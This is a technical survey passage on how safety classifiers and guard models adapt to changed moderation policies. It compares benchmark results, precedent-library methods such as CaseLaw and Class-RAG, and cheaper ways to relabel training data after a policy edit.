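| Model | Accuracy, original DynaBench | Accuracy, edited DynaBench | Average time per item, DynaBench (edited) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 67.4% | 65.0% | 7.0 s |
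| DynaGuard-4B | 71.8% | 59.5% | 0.2 s |
| DynaGuard-8B | – | 71.8% | 1.1 s |
| LPG (4 billion parameters) | 73.9% | 72.2% | 0.9 s |

The edits lowered DynaGuard-4B's score by 12 points and LPG's by only 2. Much of LPG's robustness came from the training data. A version of LPG without the ten internal steps still scored 68.1% on the edited set, keeping about two thirds of LPG's lead over DynaGuard-4B.

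LPG leads DynaGuard-8B by only 0.4 points, although the larger DynaGuard did badly when the broken rules were deleted from the policy. Deleted rules affect only a minority of the edited set, so even here overall accuracy hides much of that failure. Li and colleagues don't separately report how often LPG changed its verdict after a deletion, so the size of its improvement on that test is unclear.

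### One image under many policies

PolicyShiftBench, the benchmark introduced in *PolicyShiftGuard*, has 2,000 test questions about 265 images, 262 of which are acceptable under some of its policies and forbidden under others. For example, a photograph of a boxing match is acceptable under a general social media policy but forbidden under one for schools.

Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows real weapons or comes from a combat sport. A majority vote settled disagreements. Each policy is also written as a small program that turns these facts into a label. The social media policy, for instance, blocks real graphic violence unless the image is a news or historical record or shows a combat sport. An image's label can therefore change only when the policy changes, not because a different annotator looked at the image. People who answered a sample of the questions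 agreed with the labels 88% to 90% of the time.

Every question combines seven policies, one for each kind of risk, such as nudity, violence or privacy. The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, groups questions by image and kind of risk. Among the pairs of questions in each group that have opposite correct labels, it takes the share in which the model answers both questions correctly, then averages these shares over all groups.

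| Model | Average F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion parameters | 76.9 | 72.1 |

Coin flips would score 25 on the second measure, but all six specialised guard models from other developers scored below 11 because they usually gave an image the same verdict whatever the policy. GuardReasoner's F1 is less impressive than it looks, because flagging everything would score 66.7 on a test where half of the correct answers are "unsafe".

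Larger general models did better, and so did models that reasoned before answering. Reasoning raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 4.4 to 17.8, but it also increased the time per image from 0.09 to 20 seconds.

PolicyShiftGuard started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, so training raised its score from 4.8 to 72.1. In the first stage, its developers fine-tuned it on complete policies while randomising the order and numbering of the rules. The second stage used the matched pairs of a blocking and an allowing policy. If $s_{\text{block}}$ and $s_{\text{pass}}$ are the model's scores for "unsafe" under the two policies, the additional loss is

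$$\max\big(0,\; m - (s_{\text{block}} - s_{\text{pass}})\big).$$

The loss is zero only when the score under the blocking policy is at least $m$ higher than the score under the other policy. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score under both, so its loss is always $m$.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after | Policy Shift Score, familiar policies | Policy Shift Score, new policies | Average F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
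| No extra training | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| First stage | 83.1 | 57.5 | 72.9 |
| Both stages | 73.8 | 70.4 | 76.9 |

Paired training improved results on new policies by 13 points but lowered them on familiar ones by 9, which is worthwhile for a deployer with its own policy. The pairs did not help without the extra loss term. Further training on the same examples with ordinary labels lowered the average F1 to 59.2, so giving a model opposite labels for one item may not be enough to make it use the policy.

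Part of the gain on new policies only made up for a loss from the first stage. Ordinary fine-tuning with a fixed rule order had reached a Policy Shift Score of 67.2 on them, compared with 57.5 with randomised order, though its average F1 was lower. Randomising the rule order removes one shortcut, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses the rules' content.

### Policies that contradict common sense

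SafeEditBench, a March 2026 image benchmark described in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tests more extreme policies. It pairs 62 unsafe images with harmless versions made with an image editor, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labeled all the images under five policies. The most permissive, L1, allows every image, while the strictest, L5, forbids even a kiss and makes 59% of the images unsafe. The measure is F1, except for L1, where it is accuracy because no image is unsafe.

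L1 allows all of the images, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged more than half of them, for an accuracy of 47%. The guard model QwenGuard-7B had an accuracy of 16%. This is fairly direct evidence that an earlier idea of harm overrode the policy text, although L1 does mention limits on incitement and harassment, which may have misled the models on some images. Llama Guard scored 100% under L1 only because it flagged almost nothing, and its F1 was zero under three of the other four policies.

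The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-VL on one policy at a time and tested it on all five.

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

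After fine-tuning on L1, the model labeled every image safe, regardless of the policy. Reinforcement learning avoided this collapse but taught the model little. After training on a policy that allows everything, the model still flagged half of the images under that policy.

Pairs helped less here than in PolicyShiftGuard. Adding images edited to remove the harm raised the overall score of a model trained by reinforcement learning from 45.6 to 49.4, barely above the untrained model's 48.7. PolicyShiftGuard, which started from the same model, scored 61.7 on this benchmark. The two projects differ in their data and methods, but the results fit well with a difference in their pairs. PolicyShiftGuard pairs the same image with a second policy, which forces the model to respond to changes in the text, whereas edited images teach it to respond to changes in the picture.

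### Real posts from Bluesky

These benchmarks contain unusually many changed or borderline items. ModerationBench tests models on ordinary traffic as well. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, in four sets of 1,000:

- Random posts, of which people judged 2% to 3% harmful.
- Posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labeled, spread evenly over nine kinds of harm. People judged 84% of them harmful.
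- Unlabeled posts that closely resembled the labeled ones. People judged 35% of these harmful.
- Posts by verified organisations such as universities and news outlets, none of them harmful.

Two of the researchers labeled every post by Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81.

Majumdar and colleagues divided Bluesky's policy into three parts. The labels (242 words) define each kind of harm. The rationale (1,574 words), from the Community Guidelines, explains the principles behind them. The details (1,198 words) list what each label covers and exempts. For instance, crude language that expresses excitement or exasperation is exempt from the "rude" label if it attacks no one. Bluesky does not publish its moderators' rules, so the researchers wrote most of the details from the documentation of the commercial image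 classifier that Bluesky uses.

With the labels alone, general-purpose models flagged far too many random posts. Adding the details roughly halved the number of flags and improved F1 by up to 25%. The rationale is longer than the details but helped less consistently, so the models were responding to the content of the rules, not just flagging less because the prompt was longer. Even so, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the two best open models, gave the same verdict on 95% to 96% of posts with all four combinations of text.

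With the complete policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 both scored 0.52, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.41. Bluesky's own service made no false flags but scored only 0.22 because it found just an eighth of the harmful posts. All of these figures are uncertain because the random set contained few harmful posts. The recall scores imply that there were 24, so each one accounts for about four percentage points of recall.

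The models also apply the same policy differently. When asked to quote the rules behind their verdicts, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 each quoted only about half of the 177 rules. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma tended to quote the definition and Qwen the exception. Two of the researchers compared such verdicts and often disagreed about which was better; their agreement was only 0.27. Some apparent failures to follow a policy therefore occur because the policy can be read in more than one way.

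### Rules compared with examples

Majumdar and colleagues also replaced the rationale and details with past decisions by Bluesky's moderation service. The prompt contained the short labels, ten posts for each kind of harm and ten safe posts. They either chose the harmful examples at random, used the most typical posts for each label, or used the posts most similar to the one under review.

Typical examples worked best. Gemini's F1 on random posts was 0.59 with them and 0.60 with the written policy. GPT-5.6 scored 0.42 with the examples and 0.41 with the policy, and Gemma scored 0.47 and 0.52. The examples raised Gemma's recall from 67% to 92% but lowered its precision from 42% to 31%. They also made it about six times slower, because every prompt included dozens of posts and images.

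The most similar examples gave the worst results. Across ten models, the share of harmless random posts flagged was 14% with typical examples, 17% with random ones and 29% with similar ones. The selection method probably caused much of this. For every post, it retrieved ten similar posts for each of nine kinds of harm but only ten safe posts, which came from organisations. A harmless but rude-sounding post therefore appeared beside many rude posts that Bluesky had labeled, with few harmless ones in the same tone to show what the rule doesn't cover.

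### Guard models compared with general models

The benchmark's least encouraging results concern two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral. Llama Guard 4 learned Meta's fixed taxonomy and was not designed for arbitrary policies. Majumdar and colleagues ran it with that taxonomy and then with Bluesky's labels and details. They gave the complete Bluesky policy to Shieldstral, which was designed to take any policy as a question. For comparison, they used a general model from each family, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small.

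| Model and policy | Random posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4, own taxonomy | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 7.3% |
| Mistral Small, Bluesky | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.6% |

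Llama Guard responded to the new policy by flagging fewer than a third as many of the organisations' posts and finding slightly more of the harmful ones. But it still missed many posts that Bluesky's policy explicitly covers, especially rude posts and non-sexual nudity, which Llama 4 usually caught. Those are milder than the harms chatbot guard models normally learn to detect, which suggests the earlier definition still influenced its verdicts.

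Shieldstral had nearly the opposite problem. It flagged almost every harmful post but also a third of random posts, so only about one flag in fifteen was correct.

### Three possible explanations

Safety training may erode a model's ability to follow instructions. The clearest evidence comes from QwenGuard, which averaged 36.0 on four general tests of answering questions about images, compared with 56.9 for Qwen2.5-VL. In one example, it answered a multiple-choice question about cars with a safety report. A model trained by reinforcement learning on the same safety data kept its general ability, scoring 57.0, so the training method, not the data alone, caused the drop.

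Erosion of instruction-following explains Shieldstral less well. Its base model answered "no" to every validation question, so it had little ability in this format to lose. However, *Shieldstral* reports that mixing a small share of a general instruction-following model into a version trained on public data raised F1 on unfamiliar categories from 61.1% to 65.3%. Stronger instruction-following helped, even if its loss was not the main problem.

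A poorly chosen threshold could explain much of Shieldstral's result. Majumdar and colleagues asked it ten questions about each post, one for each kind of harm, and flagged the post if any score reached the default threshold of 0.5. Each harmless post therefore had ten chances to be wrongly flagged. If the errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 3.9% per question would flag a third of harmless posts.

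The choice of threshold cannot explain Llama Guard's deficit in the same way. Among the randomly sampled posts, Llama Guard with Bluesky's policy flagged 12 harmful posts and 63 harmless ones, while Llama 4 flagged 20 harmful and 47 harmless. To catch as many harmful posts as Llama 4, Llama Guard would need a lower threshold, which would keep all 63 false flags and probably add more.

The third explanation is the difference between chat and social media. Llama Guard was trained on conversations with AI systems, where a harmful message often asks for something. A Bluesky post may insult someone, show a photograph or joke about the news. A model could read the policy correctly and still misjudge such posts. Model size complicates all three explanations, because Llama 4 Scout is much larger than Llama Guard 4, and Mistral Small has eight times as many parameters as Shieldstral.

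The explanations predict different results in tests that nobody has yet reported:

- To test the threshold, rank the random posts by Shieldstral's highest score and take the top 97, the number that Mistral Small flagged. If about 21 of them are harmful, as with Mistral, Shieldstral ranks posts just as well and only its threshold is wrong.
- To test the mismatch, run a guard model and its general counterpart on chat messages under Bluesky's policy. If the guard model's deficit disappears, the unfamiliar posts caused it.
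- To test for erosion, give a guard model and the exact model from which it was trained the same items before and after a rule changes. If training caused the problem, the guard model's verdicts and scores will respond less to the change, even on chat messages.

The last test should record scores as well as verdicts. If deleting a rule lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.60, the verdict at a threshold of 0.5 stays the same, but the drop shows that the model used the rule. If the score stays at 0.95, that suggests the model ignores the rule.

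### Why developers report better results

Shieldstral's developers reported an F1 of 91.3% on their own test of unfamiliar categories, compared with 13% on random Bluesky posts. Much of the gap comes from the difference in prevalence, the share of correct answers that are "yes". On the developers' similar validation set, prevalence was about 62% and F1 was 88.7%. At a prevalence of 2.4%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 15% and an F1 of about 25%. Asking ten questions per post could explain most of the remaining difference.

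On posts that Bluesky had already labeled, Shieldstral's F1 was 91%, as high as in its developers' test. This score is no evidence that the model followed Bluesky's policy, because 84% of those posts were harmful and flagging every post would also give an F1 of 91%.

The developers' test also differs in content, because even its "no" items contained some kind of harm. It included none of the ordinary jokes, complaints and news that make up most of a social network's traffic. The gap has another cause for DynaGuard. Its developers tested whether it could find a broken rule on a list, and a model that reacts to suspicious conversations can often do that without checking which rules are on it.

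Developers also tend to test on material that resembles their training data. On GuardSet-X, which supplied part of its training data, LPG's F1 was 96.9, almost 18 points above DynaGuard-4B's. LPG had not trained on PolicyGuardBench, a set of rules for AI agents that browse the web, and there it scored 77.9 to DynaGuard-4B's 77.0. PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy was 86% on policies from its training and 70% on new ones. A deployer's own policy is normally new to the model, so the scores on new material are the better guide to how the model will perform.

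## Can stored past decisions carry the new policy?

A deployer can also convey a policy through a library of past decisions, classifying each new item by the labels of the most similar stored cases. To change the policy, the deployer edits those labels, and the change applies from the next message.

### How an edit changes a vote

The simplest method is nearest-neighbour voting:

1. Run every stored case through a frozen embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, and save the result.
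2. Embed the new item in the same way.
3. Find the $k$ stored cases with the highest cosine similarity to the new item. This measure is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.
4. Give the item the label that most of these cases have.

Suppose the harm-reduction service receives the message "I'm taking MDMA on Saturday. How much water should I drink?" and retrieves five cases.

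| Stored case | Similarity | Old label | New label |
|---|---:|---|---|
| "How much should I drink if I take ecstasy at a festival?" | 0.93 | harmful | allowed |
| "Is it safe to take MDMA two days in a row?" | 0.88 | harmful | allowed |
| "How long should I wait before a second pill?" | 0.84 | harmful | allowed |
| "Where can I get MDMA for Saturday?" | 0.81 | harmful | harmful |
| "How much water should I drink when I go running?" | 0.79 | allowed | allowed |

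With the old labels, the vote is four to one for "harmful". After the service relabels the three safer-use questions, the vote is four to one for "allowed", although the similarities are the same. A request for a seller would mostly retrieve other requests for sellers, whose labels have not changed, so the service would still flag it.

Voting also tolerates a few missed cases. If all 16 neighbours of a message are safer-use questions, and the service has relabeled a random 80% of such cases, at least nine of the 16 will have the new label 99% of the time. With only 60% relabeled, that falls to 72%. Real omissions are less random. If a search misses every case that uses a certain slang word, new messages with that word will keep getting the old verdict.

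### CaseLaw

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a voting system for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu (RedNote). It adds two steps to the simple vote.

The first is structured extraction, in which a model called NoteCap reads a post's text, images, video and speech and writes a short record of it. The record quotes six to eight passages that may indicate risk, summarises the main claim, and names the topic, subtopic and type of expression, such as a complaint. The embedding model reads this record instead of the raw post. Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap on 100,000 posts annotated for their content, not their risk level, and then froze it.

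The second is a separate similarity threshold for each stored case. A case votes only if its similarity to the new post reaches its threshold. In the table above, a threshold of 0.85 would exclude the request for MDMA from the vote. Lu and colleagues chose the thresholds using labeled validation posts, balancing missed violations against false flags. Cases whose harm is only implied have higher thresholds, so they vote only on close matches.

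The full system retrieves 16 neighbours from a library of 40,000 cases. Each eligible case has one vote, and average similarity breaks ties. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human reviewer.

To test the system, Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 posts on relations between men and women. Twenty moderators sorted them into four levels of risk, from safe to high, by how strongly the posts set the sexes against each other. A revised policy then added exemptions for personal feelings (such as regret over a lost relationship), constructive views, general legal information, and factual statements about one individual. The exemptions lowered the risk level of 10,000 posts. The table shows average precision and recall over the four levels.

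| Method | Original policy, precision / recall | Revised policy, precision / recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policy text in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |
| Retrieved examples with the old labels | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% |
| Llama Guard | 58.8% / 58.8% | 50.3% / 50.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% / 78.6% | 66.0% / 66.1% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |

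CaseLaw lost less than two points, while the fine-tuned model lost 11 to 12.

### Which methods received the new labels?

CaseLaw needed no retraining after the revision, but Lu and colleagues did give it new labels by updating the affected cases in its library. The comparison is fair only if the other methods also received the new labels.

The model with only the policy text had no labels, and the one with retrieved examples kept the old labels by design. It is less clear whether the two strongest competitors had the revised labels. The paper describes the fine-tuned model as having "policy information in the training context", but neither the main text nor the appendices mention retraining it on the revised labels. Class-RAG, a retrieval system from Meta, has an editable library, but the paper doesn't report whether anyone relabeled it.

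The results suggest that the fine-tuned model kept applying what it had learned before the revision. This estimate treats its average recall of 76.6% as its accuracy and assumes that it makes errors equally often on changed and unchanged posts. If it gave the same verdicts after the revision, it would still be right on 76.6% of the unchanged posts, which are 80% of the total, so they would contribute 61 points. On the changed posts, it could be right only where its old verdict had been wrong, which adds at most 5 points. The expected result is therefore between 61% and 66%, and the reported recall is 65.6%. The same calculation for Class-RAG gives 63% to 67%, and its reported recall is 66.1%. The method that definitely kept its old labels also lost 11 points.

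The experiment therefore shows that an updated library is better than a classifier that was probably outdated, but not that voting makes better use of new labels than training does. To test that, Lu and colleagues could have retrained the fine-tuned model on the revised labels of the same 40,000 posts, or fitted a new head on CaseLaw's embeddings.

Labeling may also remain the largest part of the work. If the revision affected the library at the same rate as the whole benchmark, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed new labels. Lu and colleagues recommend searching for such cases by keyword and by similarity to example posts, then having moderators read the candidates and correct their labels. If half of the candidates needed a change, moderators would read 16,000 posts, which would take 133 hours at 30 seconds each. This is less work than rereading all 40,000, but a deployer could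 use the same search to select training examples for relabeling. The benchmark already had revised labels for every post, so the results don't show how much accuracy falls when the search misses cases that need new labels.

A smaller library would be easier to maintain but less accurate. Macro-F1 was 64.0 with 1,000 cases, 72.3 with 5,000, 78.4 with 20,000 and 83.8 with 40,000. Retrieving more neighbours also helped, but the gains were small beyond 16.

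The results under the original policy are a fairer comparison of the methods, because no labels were out of date. CaseLaw led the fine-tuned model by about seven points there, though much of this lead probably came from NoteCap and its 100,000 extra annotated posts. In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, where guessing would give 50% precision and recall, CaseLaw identified safe posts with 86% precision and 88% recall. These fell to 66% and 69% when the embedding model read the raw posts instead of NoteCap's records. A deployer with only an off-the-shelf embedding model would therefore probably get much weaker results.

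### Precedents as context for a language model

In CaseLaw, the stored labels alone determine the verdict. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a language model to decide from the precedents. For each prompt, the system retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, with a short explanation of each label. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters takes all four as input and outputs a probability that the prompt is unsafe. The model cannot just count labels, because there are always two examples on each side.

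The main attraction is speed. Chen and colleagues estimate that a library edit takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar system lets Google enforce rules against new kinds of violation within days.

Class-RAG adapted well to unfamiliar data in a test where the definition of harm did not change. After learning from one collection of prompts for image generators, it had an AUPRC of only 0.229 on another, I2P++. Adding 1,691 examples to the library, mostly from I2P++'s own validation set, raised this to 0.791. But the unsafe prompts in I2P++ come from one source and the safe ones are photo captions from another, so some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising the source. The 1,691 examples were also selected from a larger set of over 9,000 labeled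 examples.

In a second experiment, which is more relevant to a policy change, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library, removed the explanations and classified the same test prompts again. Class-RAG changed its classification for more than 99% of the prompts it had correctly called safe, but for only 12% of those it had correctly called unsafe. The precedents could make the classifier stricter but rarely more lenient. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's safety training. The classifier's own fine-tuning may also have contributed, since it used prompts from the same collection with their original labels.

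If these rates held at the harm-reduction service, Class-RAG would catch all ten false cures but clear only about 7 of the 60 safer-use questions. It would flag 93 messages, 40 of them correctly, for a precision of 43% and an F1 of 60%. Reversing every label is an extreme test, and a language model might follow a narrow, well-explained exception more readily. Still, the result may also help explain Class-RAG's losses on Xiaohongshu's benchmark, where every exemption made the policy more lenient. Even with a relabeled library, the classifier might have kept flagging many exempted posts.

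### PolicyMem: storing policies instead of cases

Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyMem*, keep the idea of an editable memory but store one entry for each policy. A trained model turns the policy's description into eight perpendicular directions in a space of 256 dimensions. It also turns each pair of a user's query and an AI response into a list of numbers $z$ of length 1 in the same space. If the columns of $U_p$ are the directions for policy $p$, the score is

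$$e_p = \lVert U_p^\top z \rVert^2,$$

the share of $z$'s squared length that lies in those directions. It ranges from 0 to 1. The model bases its verdict on seven summary numbers, such as the highest score and the average, without rereading the conversation or the policies.

On five safety benchmarks, PolicyMem averaged an F1 of 88.7 for unsafe responses. A version of Class-RAG, also with 3 billion parameters, averaged 66.9, and the best ordinary guard model, WildGuard, scored 86.3. This version of PolicyMem was trained separately on each benchmark's training set, which had 13,000 to 136,000 examples, and that probably accounts for some of its lead.

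Bei and colleagues also added the 20 policies of Aegis 2.0 to a trained memory. Given only the written descriptions, the model detected unsafe responses at 92% of the level of a model trained on all the policies together. It was much worse at identifying which policy was broken, with a mean average precision of 0.271. Training on fifty labeled examples per policy, or up to 1,000 in all, raised this score to 93% of the jointly trained model's level. This training updates the model's weights, so it can also change verdicts under older policies.

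Much of what Aegis 2.0 forbids was already harmful under the earlier policies, which helps explain the good detection without labels. It would be harder to add an exception that allows content flagged under those policies. Bei and colleagues prove that two policies' scores for the same item can differ by at most the sine of the largest angle between their sets of directions. Suppose the service deletes its policy on drug use but keeps one on drug sales, and the largest angle between them is 10 degrees. A question about safer drug use that scored 0.80 under the deleted policy would still score at least 0.63 under the drug sales policy. Training discourages such overlap, but Bei and colleagues report no test in which a policy change makes flagged content acceptable.

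### Choosing examples for a prompt

A deployer without a retrieval-trained classifier can put a few decided cases into the prompt of a general-purpose model. Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* to identify harmful YouTube videos from their titles. Adding examples raised accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The number of examples hardly mattered; GPT-4o mini was right 78.2% of the time with 8 examples and 78.1% with 14. However, the eight examples were different for each title, so the method needed a larger pool of labeled videos to choose from.

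How the system chose the examples mattered more. The best method picked examples that together covered the different aspects of the title. For a title about winning money from an online game, it might retrieve one example about gambling and another about get-rich-quick offers. Forcing the set to contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples generally made results worse. Majumdar and colleagues also got poor results from using similar posts in fixed numbers per label, although their best examples performed as well as the written policy but cost more.

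*Order Matters* (2025) defines selection sensitivity as the change in accuracy when different examples appear in a fixed order, and order sensitivity as the change when the same examples appear in a different order. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit promotion online, found that for yes/no decisions, order matters most with very few examples and hardly at all with many. Bonagiri and colleagues found that placing the most similar example last helped OpenAI's models but not Mistral or Llama 2.

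Choosing examples in advance is also difficult. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) found that whether one example is better than none depends heavily on which example is used. Examples they selected for performing well in many different orders did worse than random ones. The harm-reduction service should therefore test several sets of examples on labeled messages before relying on one, which increases the number of labels it needs.

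### When the nearest cases give the wrong answer

A new category has no precedents at first. The service's library may contain old messages promoting false cures, but they are labelled "allowed" until someone changes the label. If the library has none, a search for cases similar to a new false cure will return ordinary messages about treatment and recovery, which are also labelled "allowed". CaseLaw's referral to a human reviewer helps only if none of the returned messages is similar enough to vote. When all 16 neighbours vote, a category with fewer than nine stored cases cannot win a majority. The service would have to find or write more examples, or set the thresholds so that the recovery messages don't vote.

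Copying one advertisement nine times would not be a good substitute. Lu and colleagues found that macro-F1 fell from 83.8 to 69.5 when three quarters of the library belonged to groups of near-duplicates. It fell similarly, to 69.3, when the library had eight times as many cases of the most common label as of the rarest, and recall for the worst-served label fell from 77% to 51%. Under the service's new policy, allowed messages outnumber harmful ones by 24 to 1, so a library copied directly from its traffic would be far more unbalanced than the one they tested.

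Similarity can also reflect the wrong property. Consider the message "This tea is supposed to end heroin addiction in a week. Is that true?" Its nearest neighbours may all be advertisements for such teas, labelled "harmful". The new policy forbids promoting false cures but not asking about them, so the vote would wrongly flag the question. Adding more advertisements to the library would make this error more likely. Adding questions about false cures would help, but only if the frozen embedding separates asking from promoting.

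*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) addresses this problem by adding a step between retrieval and the vote. A person or a language model compares each retrieved case with the new one and marks it as a precedent or not applicable. Only the precedents count towards the decision. For the question about the tea, the reviewer would mark the advertisements as not applicable.

The tests used decisions to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities and toxicity ratings from two groups of people. In four of the five groups, language models were 21 to 33 percentage points more accurate with 15 retrieved cases than with written guidelines. The difference in the fifth was not statistically significant. Human decision-makers gained 16 to 23 points in the same four groups.

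In those four groups, the gain depended on making the precedents binding. When people saw the same cases but could decide freely, they did no better than with the written rules. In the fifth group, a community that tolerates many borderline comments, people deciding freely were 20 points more accurate than with the written rules, and binding precedents gave no significant gain.

Accuracy was unreliable with only one to three retrieved cases, partly because sometimes none of them had the right decision. Using more cases takes more compute, because the language model compares them one at a time and 15 cases take 15 calls. The comparison step also reintroduces a model that may apply a different definition of harm. If it rejects safer-use precedents because it treats any drug question as dangerous, the service's relabeled cases won't be counted in the vote.

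## When is relabeling the training data worth its cost?

After a policy change, both the precedent library and the old training set need new labels. A deployer that has this data can correct the labels and retrain a classifier. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), a paper on moderation with language models, observes that relabeling old data after a guideline changes is often impractical. That is fair if people have to reread everything, but two procedures are cheaper. People can relabel only the items that the policy edit could affect, or a large model can generate new labels for training a small classifier.

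### Relabeling only what the edit can change

Suppose the harm-reduction service has an archive of 100,000 labeled messages in the usual proportions: 90,000 benign messages, 6,000 questions about safer use, 3,000 requests for sellers and 1,000 false cures. Under the old policy, annotators marked 9,000 of them as harmful. The new policy is a logical formula built on the old one:

$$\text{new} = (\text{old} \wedge \neg\,\text{exception}) \vee \text{new category}.$$

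An exception can only change a label from "harmful" to "allowed", so it can affect only the 9,000 messages that the old policy labeled harmful, and annotators read all of them. A new category can only change a label from "allowed" to "harmful", so the service searches the other 91,000 messages for possible false cures. If the search selects 3,000 of them, annotators read 12,000 messages in total instead of 100,000.

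The labels still need checking. *Case as Judge* (2026), the paper on CaseLaw, describes how moderators labeled that system's first cases. Two people independently reviewed a random 10% of each round, and the batch passed only if agreement exceeded 95%. Labeling 10% of the service's items a second time would add 1,200 labels.

*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) proves a more general rule for policies written as logical formulas. Changing one condition cannot affect an item's label if an unchanged condition already settles it. For example, a message that contains a death threat stays harmful however the drug rule changes, so nobody has to reread it.

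Lamaakal tested this on financial, census, network and citation data, with rules such as a limit on the size of a payment. The method re-examined 14.7% of the records and found 94.6% of those whose labels had changed. The updated classifiers had a macro-F1 of 90.2, compared with 90.7 after full relabeling and 78.9 without an update. According to the proof, the method misses no changed record, so the implementation fell somewhat short of it. In one baseline, re-examining a random 14.7% of the records supposedly found 71.1% of the changed ones, when it should find about 14.7%, so the recall figures may measure something else.

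In these tests, a computer could apply the new rule by itself. It can check whether a payment exceeds a limit, but a person or a model has to read a message to tell whether it asks about safer use. The shortcut also assumes the old labels were right. If annotators overlooked 100 requests for sellers, neither the review of old positives nor a search for false cures would find them.

A deployer could instead spend its budget on labeling new items. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, recommend this for image collections whose classes become finer, because it produces more labeled data in total. In one test, the labels for wildlife photographs changed from broad biological orders to species. Labeling new photographs and using the old labels as hints gave an accuracy of 84.34%, almost the same as the 84.51% from giving every photograph a species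 label. The old labels in that test were still correct, though less precise, but when a policy gains an exception, many old labels become false and would teach the classifier the old policy. The service could follow the advice only if it deleted the 9,000 old positives and labeled recently flagged messages in their place.

### When the search misses something

Suppose the search finds 800 of the 1,000 false cures. The other 200 stay in the training set with the label "allowed", which is now wrong.

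As with missed precedents, scattered errors do less harm than a systematic gap. If the search terms were "cure" and "detox", the messages missed may all use another phrase, such as "get clean in three days", and the classifier learns to let that phrase through. A test set from the same archive would contain the same labeling mistake, so the classifier's misses would count as correct.

Reading the remaining 88,000 messages would find all 200 missing false cures. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowd workers 8.3 cents a label in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*. At that price, reading the messages would cost about 7,300 dollars, or 37 dollars for each false cure found. A second search with different words is a better next step. If it returned another 3,000 messages that included half of the missing false cures, labeling them would cost 249 dollars, or about 2.50 dollars for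 each false cure found.

### Binocular Labeling

A large model can label the archive for much less, but it may misread the policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues developed a check for this, called Binocular Labeling, when they created CoPE's training data:

1. Write the policy by hand.
2. Ask a language model to change the wording as much as possible while keeping the meaning, format and length, then lightly correct the result.
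3. Have a labeling model apply each wording to the same items. Chakrabarti and colleagues used SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4.
4. Set aside the items with matching labels. People read only the mismatches and choose the label that follows the original policy more faithfully.
5. Revise the policy to remove the ambiguities behind the mismatches. Repeat from step 2 until the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9.
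6. Settle the remaining mismatches by hand.

If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of items flagged under the two wordings, the F1 between them is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

Suppose each wording flags 4,000 of the service's 100,000 messages and the F1 between them is 0.9. The two sets then share 3,600 flags, and each has 400 of its own. People have to read those 800 messages in that round, compared with 12,000 in selective relabeling.

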